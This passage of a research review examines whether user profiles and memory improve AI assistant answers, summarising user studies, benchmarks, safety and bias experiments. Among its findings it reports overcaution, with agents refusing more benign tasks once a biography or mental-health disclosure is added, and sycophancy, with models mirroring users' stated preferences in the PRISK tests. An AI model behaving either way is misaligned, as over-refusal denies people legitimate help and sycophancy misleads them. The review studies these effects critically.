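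The richer profile made almost no difference to ratings. Participants rated the demographic version 0.91 points lower than the version with a summary, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.71 points lower to 1.90 points higher. Old information is unlikely to be the reason, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. The average ratings in one footnote, 52 for demographics and 59 for summaries, are hard to reconcile with this regression. That 7-point gap looks much more like the difference between the two model sizes.

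Unexpectedly, participants rated the 70-billion-parameter version 6.0 points below the smaller one, a large difference. This complicates the main result, because the generic model appears to have been the smaller Llama. If so, half of the profile-aware answers came from the larger, lower-rated model, while none of the profile-free answers did. By a rough calculation from the published regressions, the small model scored only about one point lower with a profile than without one, too little to distinguish from no effect. PRISM-X is therefore good evidence that these profiles didn't help, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

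Kirk and colleagues also caution that they used small open-weight models and did not optimize the prompts. They expect profile prompting to work better with the most capable models.

#### Individual tastes and shared ones

Training on preferences worked better than describing them in the prompt, but most of the gain came without tailoring the model to the individual. The model trained on pooled ratings had about three quarters of the individually trained model's advantage over the generic one. Training on each person's own preferences added 1.46 points out of 100. In the rankings after the full conversations, the two trained models did not differ significantly.

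One explanation is that people from many countries mostly like the same things in an answer. Another is that participants raised similar subjects to those they had raised in 2023, so the pooled model had in effect learned their tastes by topic. The trained models also wrote longer answers, averaging 355 characters, but the individually trained model's lead over the generic one remained significant after adjusting for length.

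### The simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the person's demographics, stated preferences and description of their values. These simulated participants picked the real person's favourite model 32% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They were more accurate when they read the real participant's four conversations than when they held their own. A perfect score is unrealistic because the real participants were not fully consistent. The model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of trials.

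The order of the models strongly affected how the simulated users ranked them. After holding their own conversations, simulated users ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last model best 7.2% of the time. Real people ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Because Kirk and colleagues randomized the order, this bias mostly averaged out in the overall ranking.

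Simulated users also favoured safe policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, while only the real participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or recent news. On a ten-point scale of how natural the messages sounded, real people's messages averaged 7.28 and simulated users' 2.27, since people write in fragments and make mistakes. Simulated users praised and agreed with the assistant more than real people did (3.41 against 1.18).

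Simulated users also volunteered more about their lives and values than real people did, and they more often repeated phrases from their own profiles. Repeating the profile reveals it to the assistant that wasn't given one, which could make the difference between the two assistants look smaller than it would with real people. In a privacy study, the same behavior could exaggerate how much people disclose.

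The models also responded differently to simulated users. In conversations with real people, a more flattering message from either side tended to bring a more flattering reply. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model became slightly less so in its next message. Longer simulated conversations may therefore drift further from real ones.

### Five days of relationship advice

A few minutes of conversation might not be enough to show the value of an assistant that knows its user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study at Google DeepMind, followed 992 people through five days of conversations. Each day, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes asking a chatbot for advice on an assigned topic, such as setting boundaries or preparing for a difficult conversation.

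The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the control group, the chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. In the survey group, it had a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant's background, personality, recent life events, diet, hobbies, politics and values. In the memory group, it had a running summary of the earlier sessions. Everyone filled in the questionnaire, so doing so can't explain differences between the groups.

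Participants noticed the personalization. On a seven-point scale of how personalized the chatbot seemed, the survey group rated it 0.94 points higher than the control group did, and the memory group rated it 0.80 points higher. These differences are fairly large (0.79 and 0.67 standard deviations). In PRISM-X, by contrast, people thought the model with their profile knew them least.

But participants did not find the personalized chatbot better. Closeness to the chatbot averaged 4.22 in the survey group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.16 in the control group. The survey group's 0.06-point lead over the control group has a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.3, so the trial does not rule out a small benefit. Ratings of competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 points per session across the groups, and personalization did not speed up either rise. Without a control group, this improvement from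 repeated use could have been mistaken for an effect of the profile or the memory.

A profile may have had little to add on this subject. Someone asking how to talk to a sister about a broken promise will normally explain the situation, and that explanation is likely to be more useful than a line about the person's diet or politics. The results could be different for tasks where people leave out facts the assistant needs.

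#### An accidental control

On the first day, participants in both personalized groups were less willing than the control group to accept and act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.39 points in the survey group and 0.34 in the memory group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can feel intrusive if it seems to know someone before building any rapport.

This can't explain the result in the memory group, because on the first day there were no earlier sessions to remember. The chatbot had no more information about these participants than the control chatbot did, but it had been instructed to personalize. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the difference in system prompts may be responsible.

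According to the prompt, the model knew a great deal about the user, so very few of its answers should be generic. But on the first day, the model didn't know a great deal about users in the memory group. The instruction might have made it try too hard to be specific, though the trial didn't test this. The printed prompts also differ in that only the personalized version includes an instruction to match the user's tone and emotional intensity and to avoid escalating.

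The memory group's first day happened to be close to the instruction-only control described earlier, and it showed most of the drop. The survey group, which had the same instruction and a full profile, was only 0.05 points lower. The facts in the profile seem to have had little effect on whether people were willing to take the advice, at least on the first day.

Willingness to take advice rose in all three groups over the week, slightly faster in the survey group than in the control group (by 0.05 points per session, p = 0.046). These analyses were exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests, so this difference could easily be due to chance, though the first-day drop is much less likely to be.

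#### How much people disclosed

People might reveal more to an assistant that remembers their previous conversation. To test this, Akbulut and colleagues used a model to split participants' messages into separate statements and count those that expressed feelings, opinions, personal experiences or facts about the speaker. The average count was 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group. The difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.052).

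The trend over time was clearer. The count rose by 0.16 per session in the control group and by 0.10 more than that in the memory group (p = 0.011). This suggests that an assistant with memory gradually collects more information from its user. The additional statements were mostly opinions and personal experiences. A taste in wine counted the same as a painful memory, so the higher count doesn't show that people revealed more sensitive things. The groups did not differ in how deep and intimate participants said the conversations were.

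Regret about sharing information was an estimated 0.14 points higher in the survey group (p = 0.288 after correction), and creepiness was an estimated 0.19 points lower in the memory group (p = 0.150). Neither difference was statistically significant, although a figure caption in the paper suggests that the survey profile may have increased regret and that memory made the chatbot seem less creepy.

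At the end of the week, participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could use suggestions from an AI assistant. Half of the suggestions were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The personalized groups accepted no more of these than the control group did, so five days with a personalized chatbot had not made people noticeably less critical of its suggestions.

### People's own questions

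In both experiments, the researchers chose the subject of some or all of the conversations. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead used questions that people had already asked ChatGPT. Participants ran a prompt in their ChatGPT accounts to extract a profile, 100 recent questions and their preferences on about ten topics, and then added events from the past month. For each question, the system retrieved nine entries from this material. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered the question once with the entries and once without.

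The participants judged pairs of answers to their own questions. After removing unreliable responses, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people. They also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the information it had.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with personal information | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it only if it would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
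| Use it where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use it whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

With the ordinary instruction (middle row), people were about evenly divided. Pushing the model to personalize made its answers less popular, while the cautious instruction gave at most a small advantage. So the instruction to personalize appears to matter here too, and developers who want users to notice a memory feature have a reason to push the model to personalize, even though users like those answers least.

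The results also differed between models. With the ordinary instruction, people preferred the personalized answer more often than the generic one for Claude Opus 5 (48.1% against 36.5%) and GPT-5.2 (44.1% against 34.9%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they preferred the generic answer more often (59.5% against 30.7%). This gives some support to the idea that profiles work better with models more capable than those in PRISM-X, but capability can't be the whole explanation, since all three models are far more capable than a small Llama. If the judgments were spread evenly across the models, each model's result rests on only about 90 comparisons.

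For each participant, a model selected the 15 questions out of 100 where the personal information had changed the answer most, so these pairs are not a typical sample of what people ask. The results apply to cases where personalization is conspicuous. For many of the other 85 questions, the two answers may have been nearly interchangeable.

Individual judgments were also rather unstable. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases. Some of the even split may therefore come from people with no firm preference, rather than from disagreement between those who wanted personalization and those who didn't.

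### One fact that fits the request

The clearest gain came from adjusting answers to a single attribute, the user's expertise. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 students researched tasks in chemistry, computer science and business with a chatbot. For each question, they rated their expertise in its subject on a five-step scale from novice to expert. The chatbot then produced an ordinary answer and one with its detail, terminology and complexity adjusted to that level. Over 1,270 questions, average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for the adjusted ones.

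The invented user's profile lacked this kind of fact for the balance sheet request. An entry such as "has never read a balance sheet" would prompt the assistant to explain what a liability is. A fixed profile can't easily hold such facts, though, since a chemistry student might be an expert in one question and a novice in the next. In Park and colleagues' study, the information was always up to date and about the subject at hand.

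The gain may be somewhat inflated. Students who had just described themselves as novices could probably tell which answer was meant for novices, and might have rated it higher for following their request. The prompt for the adjusted answer also included guidance on how to write for each level, so the gain may not be due to the attribute alone. Still, it is much larger than any gain from the general profiles.

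### Why benchmarks find larger gains

Many benchmarks for personalization consist of tasks that an assistant can do well only if it knows something about the user. Ordinary use is a mixture of such tasks and others. If r is the share of requests that depend on a user attribute, G is the average gain on those requests and C is the average change on all the rest, the overall effect of a profile is:

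Δ = r × G + (1 − r) × C

Nearly every request in a benchmark of this kind needs the profile (r is close to 1), so the benchmark measures G, the gain on those requests. Suppose that a profile improves answers by 0.65 points out of 5 when it is needed, about as much as in Park and colleagues' study, and lowers the quality of other answers by 0.05 points by making them shorter or slightly strained. If one request in ten needs the profile, the overall effect is 0.065 − 0.045 = 0.02 points, which hardly anyone would notice. The one-in-ten share is only illustrative and will vary from user to user.

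*MemUse* (2026) found a similar pattern in long-term conversations with real users. Across seven versions of a memory system, satisfaction did not rise or fall with how much the system retrieved. But in the rare sessions where users explicitly called on the assistant's memory, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the assistant successfully used the remembered information in its answer (95% interval 0.12 to 0.98). This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect sessions that were going well for other reasons.

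The benchmark *CoPA* (2026) tested personalized question answering. GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 0.537 without personalization to 0.621 with a profile, and a Qwen3 model's rose from 0.582 to 0.661. Accepted answers scored 0.783, so the profile closed about a third of GPT-4o-mini's gap to them. Personalization by retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's score less, to 0.591.

Some questions in HiCUPID, the test set with 1,500 invented users, cannot be answered reliably without information about the user. In these questions, the user proposes something that clashes with an appointment mentioned in an earlier conversation, and the assistant has to point this out. With the full history in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught only 9.5% of the clashes. With three worked examples added, it caught 76.1%, and a small Llama model that Mok and colleagues trained for the task caught 98.6%. They did not test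 the models without the history, so these figures measure how well models use personal information, not how much it improves their answers.

The scoring also differs. For HiCUPID's questions about tastes and opinions, the judge compares the model's answer with a personalized reference answer and is instructed to treat personalization as one of the main criteria, so an excellent general answer would tend to lose. Many of the human evaluators told Mok and colleagues that people might prefer a general answer to an over-personalized one.

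Model judges can overrate personalization even without such instructions. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, judges playing invented researchers chose personalized suggestions for a research report over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time, although similar judges could not predict what real researchers liked. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found the same bias on questions from people's own ChatGPT accounts, where automatic judges picked the answer with personal information substantially more often than the users did. On pairs where users had a strong preference, an ordinary model judge agreed with them 59.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a judge trained on other users' choices.

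## What changes when the profile names an illness, a hardship or a social group?

Whether advice is safe can depend on facts the question leaves out. If someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, an assistant might suggest eating a little less and exercising several times a week. This is sensible advice for a healthy 27-year-old who runs, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues), which also appeared as *Safe for Whom?*, gives this example and uses "user welfare safety" to mean how safe advice is for the particular person who acts on it.

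An assistant can't take a user's anorexia into account unless it has been told about it, which is a good reason to put such facts in a profile. But personal facts can make an assistant refuse reasonable requests, or treat people differently because of their age, gender or ethnicity.

### The same advice for different people

Kempermann and colleagues selected 48 questions about health and personal finance that contained no personal details. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. High vulnerability meant several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little social support. The invented user with diabetes and a tight budget might well count as highly vulnerable.

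GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. OpenAI's o3 judged the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, both with and without a client's profile. A 3 means somewhat unsafe and a 5 means safe. The table shows ratings averaged across the three assistants.

| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5.3 | 5.6 |
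| Medium-vulnerability profile | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High-vulnerability profile | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The assistants were not given profiles in this experiment, so the table shows how well answers written without a profile suit different people. Ratings rose slightly for the least vulnerable clients when the judge read their profiles, so reading a profile did not by itself make the judge stricter.

The judge's instructions probably explain some of the drop for the others, because they listed "generic advice ignoring user's specific constraints" as an example of a moderate likelihood of harm. Any answer written without the profile is generic in this sense, so it would tend to lose points for a client with many constraints, even if the advice would do no damage. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the ratings against human experts' ratings, and they trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

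#### Telling the assistant more

A second experiment tested whether the answers became safer when users mentioned some of their circumstances. The researchers added one, three or five of the 14 facts in each profile to the question. For highly vulnerable users, the safety rating rose from about 3 to almost 4. A judge who could not see the profile still rated the answers about one point higher than a judge who could, but the difference was smaller than without the added facts.

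Professionals had ranked the facts by their relevance to safe advice, and 100 people per theme had ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The choice of ranking made no significant difference. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance. People therefore seem to have a good idea of which facts matter, although what they say they would mention may differ from what they type.

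A complete profile might have closed more of the gap, since the assistants saw at most five of the 14 facts the judge saw. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), eight models that can read images were rated safer on all five measures when they had the user's background. Some of that gain was guaranteed, because one measure was how well the answer fitted the user's context, which an answer written without that context could hardly do.

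#### Real health conversations

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied a similar test to real conversations. ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their chat histories. For 5,657 health conversations, the researchers could build a profile from what the user had revealed in earlier chats.

Without the profile, a judge model rated 26% to 38% of these conversations as high-risk, depending on the country, compared with 43% to 52% with the profile. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 percentage points. Fasting or heavy lifting may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery.

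The sample included only users who had previously revealed something relevant, and its conversations were riskier than average even without the profile, so these rates don't describe health conversations in general. The study also had no mismatched profile as a control, so the judge may have become stricter partly because the profile mentioned illness at all.

In the high-risk cases Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already disclosed the crucial fact, in the same conversation or an earlier one. They argue that ChatGPT used such facts to adapt its tone and content but did not add warnings or refer the user to a doctor. If so, a profile could make advice feel more personal without making it safer. This is less certain for facts from earlier chats, because the researchers reconstructed what information could have been available to ChatGPT, not what was in its prompt.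 Some of the conversations predate ChatGPT's memory feature.

### One sentence about mental health

A profile can also change which requests an assistant refuses. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that personal context can make a harmful request look legitimate. By contrast, *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) found that a profile mostly made agents more cautious, but with harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

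The experiment used agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search. Eight models attempted 176 tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, in both harmful and benign versions. Each task came with no biography, with a short biography, or with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The biography described a project coordinator who likes reading and movies and sometimes travels. GPT-4o, which did not see the biography, graded how much of each task the agent completed. Yildirim also recorded whether the agent refused at any point.

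The table shows the average change across the eight models, in percentage points, calculated from the results for each model.

| Change to the prompt | Harmful tasks: completion | Harmful tasks: refusals | Benign tasks: completion | Benign tasks: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the biography | −2.4 | +3.5 | −4.0 | +3.1 |
| Then add the disclosure | −1.2 | +1.9 | −3.1 | +2.1 |

Together, the biography and disclosure reduced completion of harmful tasks by 3.7 points and of benign tasks by 7.1 points. The proportional reduction was larger for harmful tasks because the agents completed far fewer of them to begin with. But users with honest intentions experience only the reduction in benign tasks.

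The averages conceal large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of benign tasks with no biography, 38.1% with one, and 46.0% when the biography also included the disclosure. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek 3.2 refused almost no benign tasks in any condition. These benign tasks are counterparts of harmful ones, so models probably refuse everyday errands much less often.

Adding the disclosure to the biography had no statistically significant effect on any single model after correction for multiple tests, for either harmful or benign tasks. But all eight models completed fewer benign tasks with the disclosure, which suggests a small real effect.

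More surprisingly, a biography with an ordinary job and a few hobbies had a larger average effect than the disclosure. With the biography alone, four models completed significantly fewer benign tasks. The experiment had no control text of similar length without personal facts, so the models could have been reacting to an unusual opening rather than to the person described.

It is also unclear whether the models respond to mental illness in particular. Yildirim tested two other disclosures, a chronic health condition and a physical disability, on three of the models. Neither significantly reduced completion of benign tasks, while the mental health disclosure did for DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 3.6 and 5.0 points. But those same drops were not significant in the main analysis, which corrected for multiple comparisons across eight models instead of three.

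Yildirim does not conclude that stigma is the cause. A model might treat the sentence as a sign that the user is vulnerable, or a safety filter might react to the words "mental health". The added caution is an unreliable safeguard, because when Yildirim added text designed to discourage refusals, the effect of the biography and disclosure varied widely between models and disappeared for some.

### Stating a user's age, gender or ethnicity

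*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give different answers to people from different social groups. The researchers asked seven models 1,666 questions, varying the user's age group, gender (male, female or non-binary) or ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White). The models were small or older, and included GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

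The questions covered medical care, legal rights, government benefits, salaries, politics, health claims and personal disputes. Most required a yes, a no or a number. Doctors had checked that the right answers to the medical questions did not depend on the user's group.

The researchers conveyed the group in six ways. They stated it in the user's message or the system prompt, gave a typical name in either place, or supplied an earlier conversation, either written by a real person from that group or generated by a model. The table shows some of the largest differences for four of these methods, in percentage points except for salaries.

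| Difference between groups | Stated in the user's message | Stated in the system prompt | Name in the system prompt | Real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised to seek medical care: 55 and over, minus 18–34 | +13.1 | +10.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Advised to seek medical care: Black minus White | +8.9 | +5.3 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| Told they could receive benefits: non-binary minus male | +7.3 | +2.7 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
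| Suggested salary: 55 and over, minus 18–34 | +$7,849 | +$5,286 | +$78 | −$177 |

In the name condition, Weeber and colleagues used unisex names in place of non-binary ones, a poor substitute because many men and women have unisex names.

The medical questions were chosen so that the answer should be the same for everyone, including older patients, whom a doctor might otherwise be quicker to see. The salary questions already gave the applicant's qualifications and years of experience, so the models were probably inferring extra experience from the applicant's age.

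The models also gave non-binary users less accurate answers in one task, judging whether the user was at fault in a dispute described on Reddit. When the user's message stated their gender, the models agreed with the Reddit community's verdict 7.1 points less often for non-binary users than for men.

The method of indicating a user's group strongly affected how often groups received different answers. Weeber and colleagues made 24 comparisons for each method, one for every combination of task and attribute. They found significant differences in 20 when the user's message stated the group, in nine with a real conversation, and in one with a name in the system prompt. For a group stated in the system prompt, the published pairwise tests show differences in ten.

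A profile with the line "Age: 58" is much more like the explicit statements than like a name or an old chat. Explicit profiles may therefore cause more unequal treatment than memory that only retrieves past conversations. Newer models might behave differently, and short answers can't show whether a model leaves out useful options for some groups.

#### Names and past conversations

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (OpenAI, 2024) examined whether ChatGPT treats users differently based on their names, which can suggest gender or ethnicity. Names were a natural choice because ChatGPT may know a user's name even if the rest of the profile is empty. The later results suggest that testing names can miss a lot of unequal treatment. A model that treats Emily and Darnell alike may still respond differently when a profile states their gender or ethnicity.

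Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, added questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of thousands of real chats by people whose backgrounds were known. Where suggested salaries differed significantly between groups, the highest and lowest groups differed by $342 on average and by at most $883. On the other subjects, the groups received different answers to at most two questions in 50.

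Individual conversations had a much greater effect, changing the suggested salary by up to $20,000. Their topic predicted the answers better than the user's group did. For example, a chat about travel could lead to a different suggested salary from a chat about job hunting. This treatment is also arbitrary, though it does not mainly affect one group. It can still produce small differences between groups because they tend to discuss different topics.

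#### More facts can reduce guessing

A user's social group may affect a model's answers more when the profile contains little else. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o's financial advice in India. When the profile gave only the user's gender, GPT-4o assigned men a starting income 60.1% higher than women's. Adding the user's district sharply reduced the overall gaps in wealth and resources.

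But more detail did not always help. Adding the user's caste left the gender gap in place and created further differences between castes. For financial advice, stating the user's income would probably work better, because the model would have less to infer.

### What users want and what they get

Removing social groups from profiles would avoid some of this unequal treatment, but users don't always want that. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each person saw 20 of 60 requests and marked the ones they wanted a personalized answer to.

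Two-thirds of respondents wanted a personalized answer to "What should I make for dinner tonight?", compared with 21% for a request to write Python code. On average, respondents wanted personalization for 56.5% of travel requests, 41.1% of health requests and 31.1% of legal requests. Black respondents and women were more likely than White respondents and men to want answers that took their race or gender into account.

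In April and May 2025, Wang and colleagues then had 800 people put 13 standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts with personalization switched on. Seven of the questions asked for recommendations and also appeared in the survey, so the researchers could compare what people wanted with what they got.

The researchers measured personalization as the share of recommendations outside the five most common ones. By this measure, the chatbots personalized more than people wanted in most areas, including movies, but less than they wanted for cuisines and dating apps. However, the measure also counts random variation and gives higher scores to areas with more possible answers. There are thousands of movies to recommend but only a few well-known dating apps, so the apparent excess of personalization may not reflect anything the chatbot knew about the user.

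The cases of too little personalization are more convincing. ChatGPT recommended both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people, but Ethiopian food to only four. It recommended an app aimed at queer people to only 14 of the 77 queer users. It recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men.

Most comparisons between racial groups and between men and women showed no significant difference. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, which many people would expect. More worryingly, Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighborhoods to men and women. There was preliminary evidence that men saw cards with slightly higher fees and neighborhoods with slightly higher incomes. US law restricts discrimination in advertising for housing and credit, but it is unclear how those rules apply to a chatbot's recommendations.

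Wang and colleagues also tested the artificial prompts common in bias research. When users wrote "Keep in mind that I am" followed by their race, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to every Black user and 6% of White users. In the real ChatGPT accounts, one person in 400 received that recommendation. Like the results of Weeber and colleagues, this suggests that stating an attribute has a much stronger effect than what a chatbot picks up in ordinary use. But telling the model to keep someone's race in mind also invites it to use that fact, which a plain line in a profile does not do.

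#### The double bind

Black respondents worried more than White respondents, and women more than men, about both stereotyped and overly generic answers. Wang and colleagues call this the personalization double bind, adapting an idea from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji. An assistant that uses someone's race or gender may reduce them to a stereotype, while one that ignores those attributes may give answers that reflect the tastes and needs of the majority. For example, a Black user who asks for haircut ideas could get suggestions based on a cliché if the assistant considers their race, or suggestions for a different type of hair if it doesn't.

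The survey may have overstated how much people worry about generic answers. Before asking about this, the researchers told respondents that internet users tend to be wealthier and Asian or White, and that default answers may be aimed at this "mainstream user". That could easily have increased concern among Black respondents. The recommendations for food and dating apps are better evidence that generic answers can fail people. Generic answers were also easier to find in these accounts than strong racial stereotypes, although the reverse might be true for assistants with fuller profiles.

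The two risks did not lead the groups to choose different settings. In every group, more than half said they would turn on each of the four kinds of personalization in the survey. In the second study, 91% of ChatGPT users said at the start that they would use its memory, but at the end, after seeing the results, only 26% chose to keep personalization on. The final question offered instructions for turning it off, which may have encouraged people to do so. Some may also have been returning to their usual setting, since the study had required them to turn personalization on.

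A single switch for personalization isn't enough, because the same person may want an assistant to consider their ethnicity for a recipe but ignore it for a loan. Users can make finer distinctions with written instructions, but no single default would suit everyone. When Wang and colleagues asked respondents to write a rule for their chatbot, 22% told it not to personalize work or professional topics, while 9% wanted personalization only for work.

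## Does a profile bring in irrelevant details or cut out useful options?

A model that receives the same profile with every request has to work out which details matter. Models often mention irrelevant personal details and leave out suggestions the person could have used. Both problems are real, but the headline figures probably overstate them.

### The PRISK experiment

PRISK, the most direct test of both problems, comes from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (August 2026) by Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one that surveyed users about race and gender. It measures irrelevant personalization (using a user attribute in an answer that does not depend on it), the narrowing of advice, and sycophancy (agreeing excessively with users or mirroring their views).

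Each profile has ten attributes: age, gender, marital status, profession, economic status, education, physical health, mental health, emotional state and a stated preference. Some profiles come from Reddit posts and others are invented. Each user also has a memory of invented past conversations, which touch on the subject of the request but don't help to answer it. For a question about the causes of the French Revolution, for example, the memory records that the user has been to Paris and enjoyed the food.

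Thirteen models answered requests in four conditions: with neither profile nor memory, with only the profile, with only memory, and with both. In the memory conditions, the system first decided whether the request needed memory. If so, it retrieved the three closest passages.

To test for irrelevant personalization, the researchers used questions whose answers are the same for everyone, such as what a price-to-earnings ratio measures. GPT-5.1 judged each answer from 1 (full of irrelevant personal details) to 5 (none), and the researchers converted the score to a percentage:

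(score − 1) / 4 × 100

For narrowing, they combined 100 open-ended advice questions with 50 invented people. They pooled the suggestions from all the answers to a question, and a model then marked which ones would be useful to each person. If A is the set of useful suggestions for a person and C is the set in the answer, then:

useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

In one published case, 16 of the 39 suggestions in the pool were useful to the person. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 19 suggestions without the profile and 12 with it. The 12 included 7 of the 16 useful suggestions, a recall of 44%. The other five were not useful, so the model had not simply removed what didn't suit the person.

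For the sycophancy score, a user whose profile says they like or dislike a school of philosophy might ask how to evaluate a philosopher from that school. The judge compares the assistant's answer with a general one and lowers the score if the assistant leans towards the user's preference.

### Similar losses from very different models

With both profile and memory, the average score fell by 45.9 percentage points for irrelevant personalization, 41.7 for useful-item recall and 61.7 for sycophancy. The profile alone caused most of the decline. The table shows scores with and without a profile, in both cases without memory. Higher is better in every column.

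| Model | Free of irrelevant details | Useful-item recall | Free of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 → 97.3 | 86.5 → 46.9 | 99.5 → 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 → 86.3 | 87.4 → 34.2 | 76.2 → 10.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 → 12.0 | 83.0 → 35.1 | 52.1 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 → 79.8 | 77.8 → 47.1 | 99.8 → 59.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 → 10.7 | 71.3 → 37.0 | 55.1 → 0.9 |
| Average of all 13 | 99.9 → 50.9 | 81.3 → 43.5 | 86.9 → 30.9 |

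The paper reports the fall from 55.1 to 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its text, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro in its results table.

GPT-5.4 seldom brought up irrelevant details and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so constantly, yet their recall with a profile was almost the same. A profile may therefore change an answer even when the answer never mentions the user. Users have no way to notice that a suggestion is missing, whereas they can spot an odd remark about their job.

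A profile can prompt very odd remarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained a balance sheet to a student who had recently become a parent, then added a note about her financial anxiety and lost sleep and suggested her college's counseling services. When a user asked what liquidity means in finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro began with condolences for the death of a grandparent, because the profile mentioned a small inheritance, then explained why liquidity was "crucial" for the user at that moment.

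A profile also reduced accuracy on standard test questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, by up to 4.3%. This loss is small, but it is easier to interpret than the other scores because each question has the same right answer for every user, so the profile could bring no offsetting benefit.

### How much of the damage is real?

A model without a profile cannot mention one, so its score for irrelevant details is close to 100 by construction. The fall of 45.9 points is therefore better read as a measure of how often models use a profile when they shouldn't than as evidence that they lost an ability. Comparing models that all have the profile is more informative here than comparing them with a model that has none.

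The sycophancy score has part of the same problem. The judge is instructed to give the lowest mark to any answer that explicitly mentions the user's preference, which an answer written without a profile can hardly do. Yet four of the models scored only 49 to 76 without a profile. These models had no information about the user's view, so the judge must sometimes have treated an answer as biased toward the user's preference when it matched by chance.

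Recall has a fairer baseline, because a general answer can also miss useful suggestions. But Hong and colleagues found that models often write less when they have a profile, and longer answers can fit more suggestions. PRISK reports no adjustment for length. The baseline is also hard to reconstruct. In the ten cases published for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the general answers contain so few suggestions that their recall could average at most 57%, but the reported baseline for that model is 77.8%. Those cases come from only two of the 100 questions, but the gap is large.

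The scores of individual models are even less reliable. Wang and colleagues ran a separate check on how many passages to retrieve, and one of its settings, three passages with a profile, was nominally the same as in the main experiment. There, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 51.0 for irrelevant details, compared with 15.6 in the main experiment, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.0, compared with 79.1, so the order of the two models reversed. The average direction of the effect is more reliable than any ranking of the models.

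People also didn't find the answers as bad as the scores imply. Annotators rated usefulness from 1 to 5:

| Type of question | Neither | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (irrelevant details) | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Advice questions (recall) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Evaluations (sycophancy) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

On factual questions, annotators rated answers with a profile slightly more useful, even though those answers lost half the possible score for avoiding irrelevant details. With both a profile and memory, recall roughly halved, but usefulness fell by only 0.3 points. The annotators were not the people in the profiles, so they may have enjoyed personal touches that those people would find intrusive. They also couldn't tell that a suggestion had been left out if they had never seen it. Wang and colleagues describe the scores as measures of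 changed behavior, which may be welcome in a companion app but unwelcome in a reference tool.

Six annotators also checked 102 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 84% to 90% of them, depending on the type. For irrelevant details and sycophancy, however, they assessed the judge's score and rationale, which is a weaker check than scoring the answers independently.

### Which suggestions disappear?

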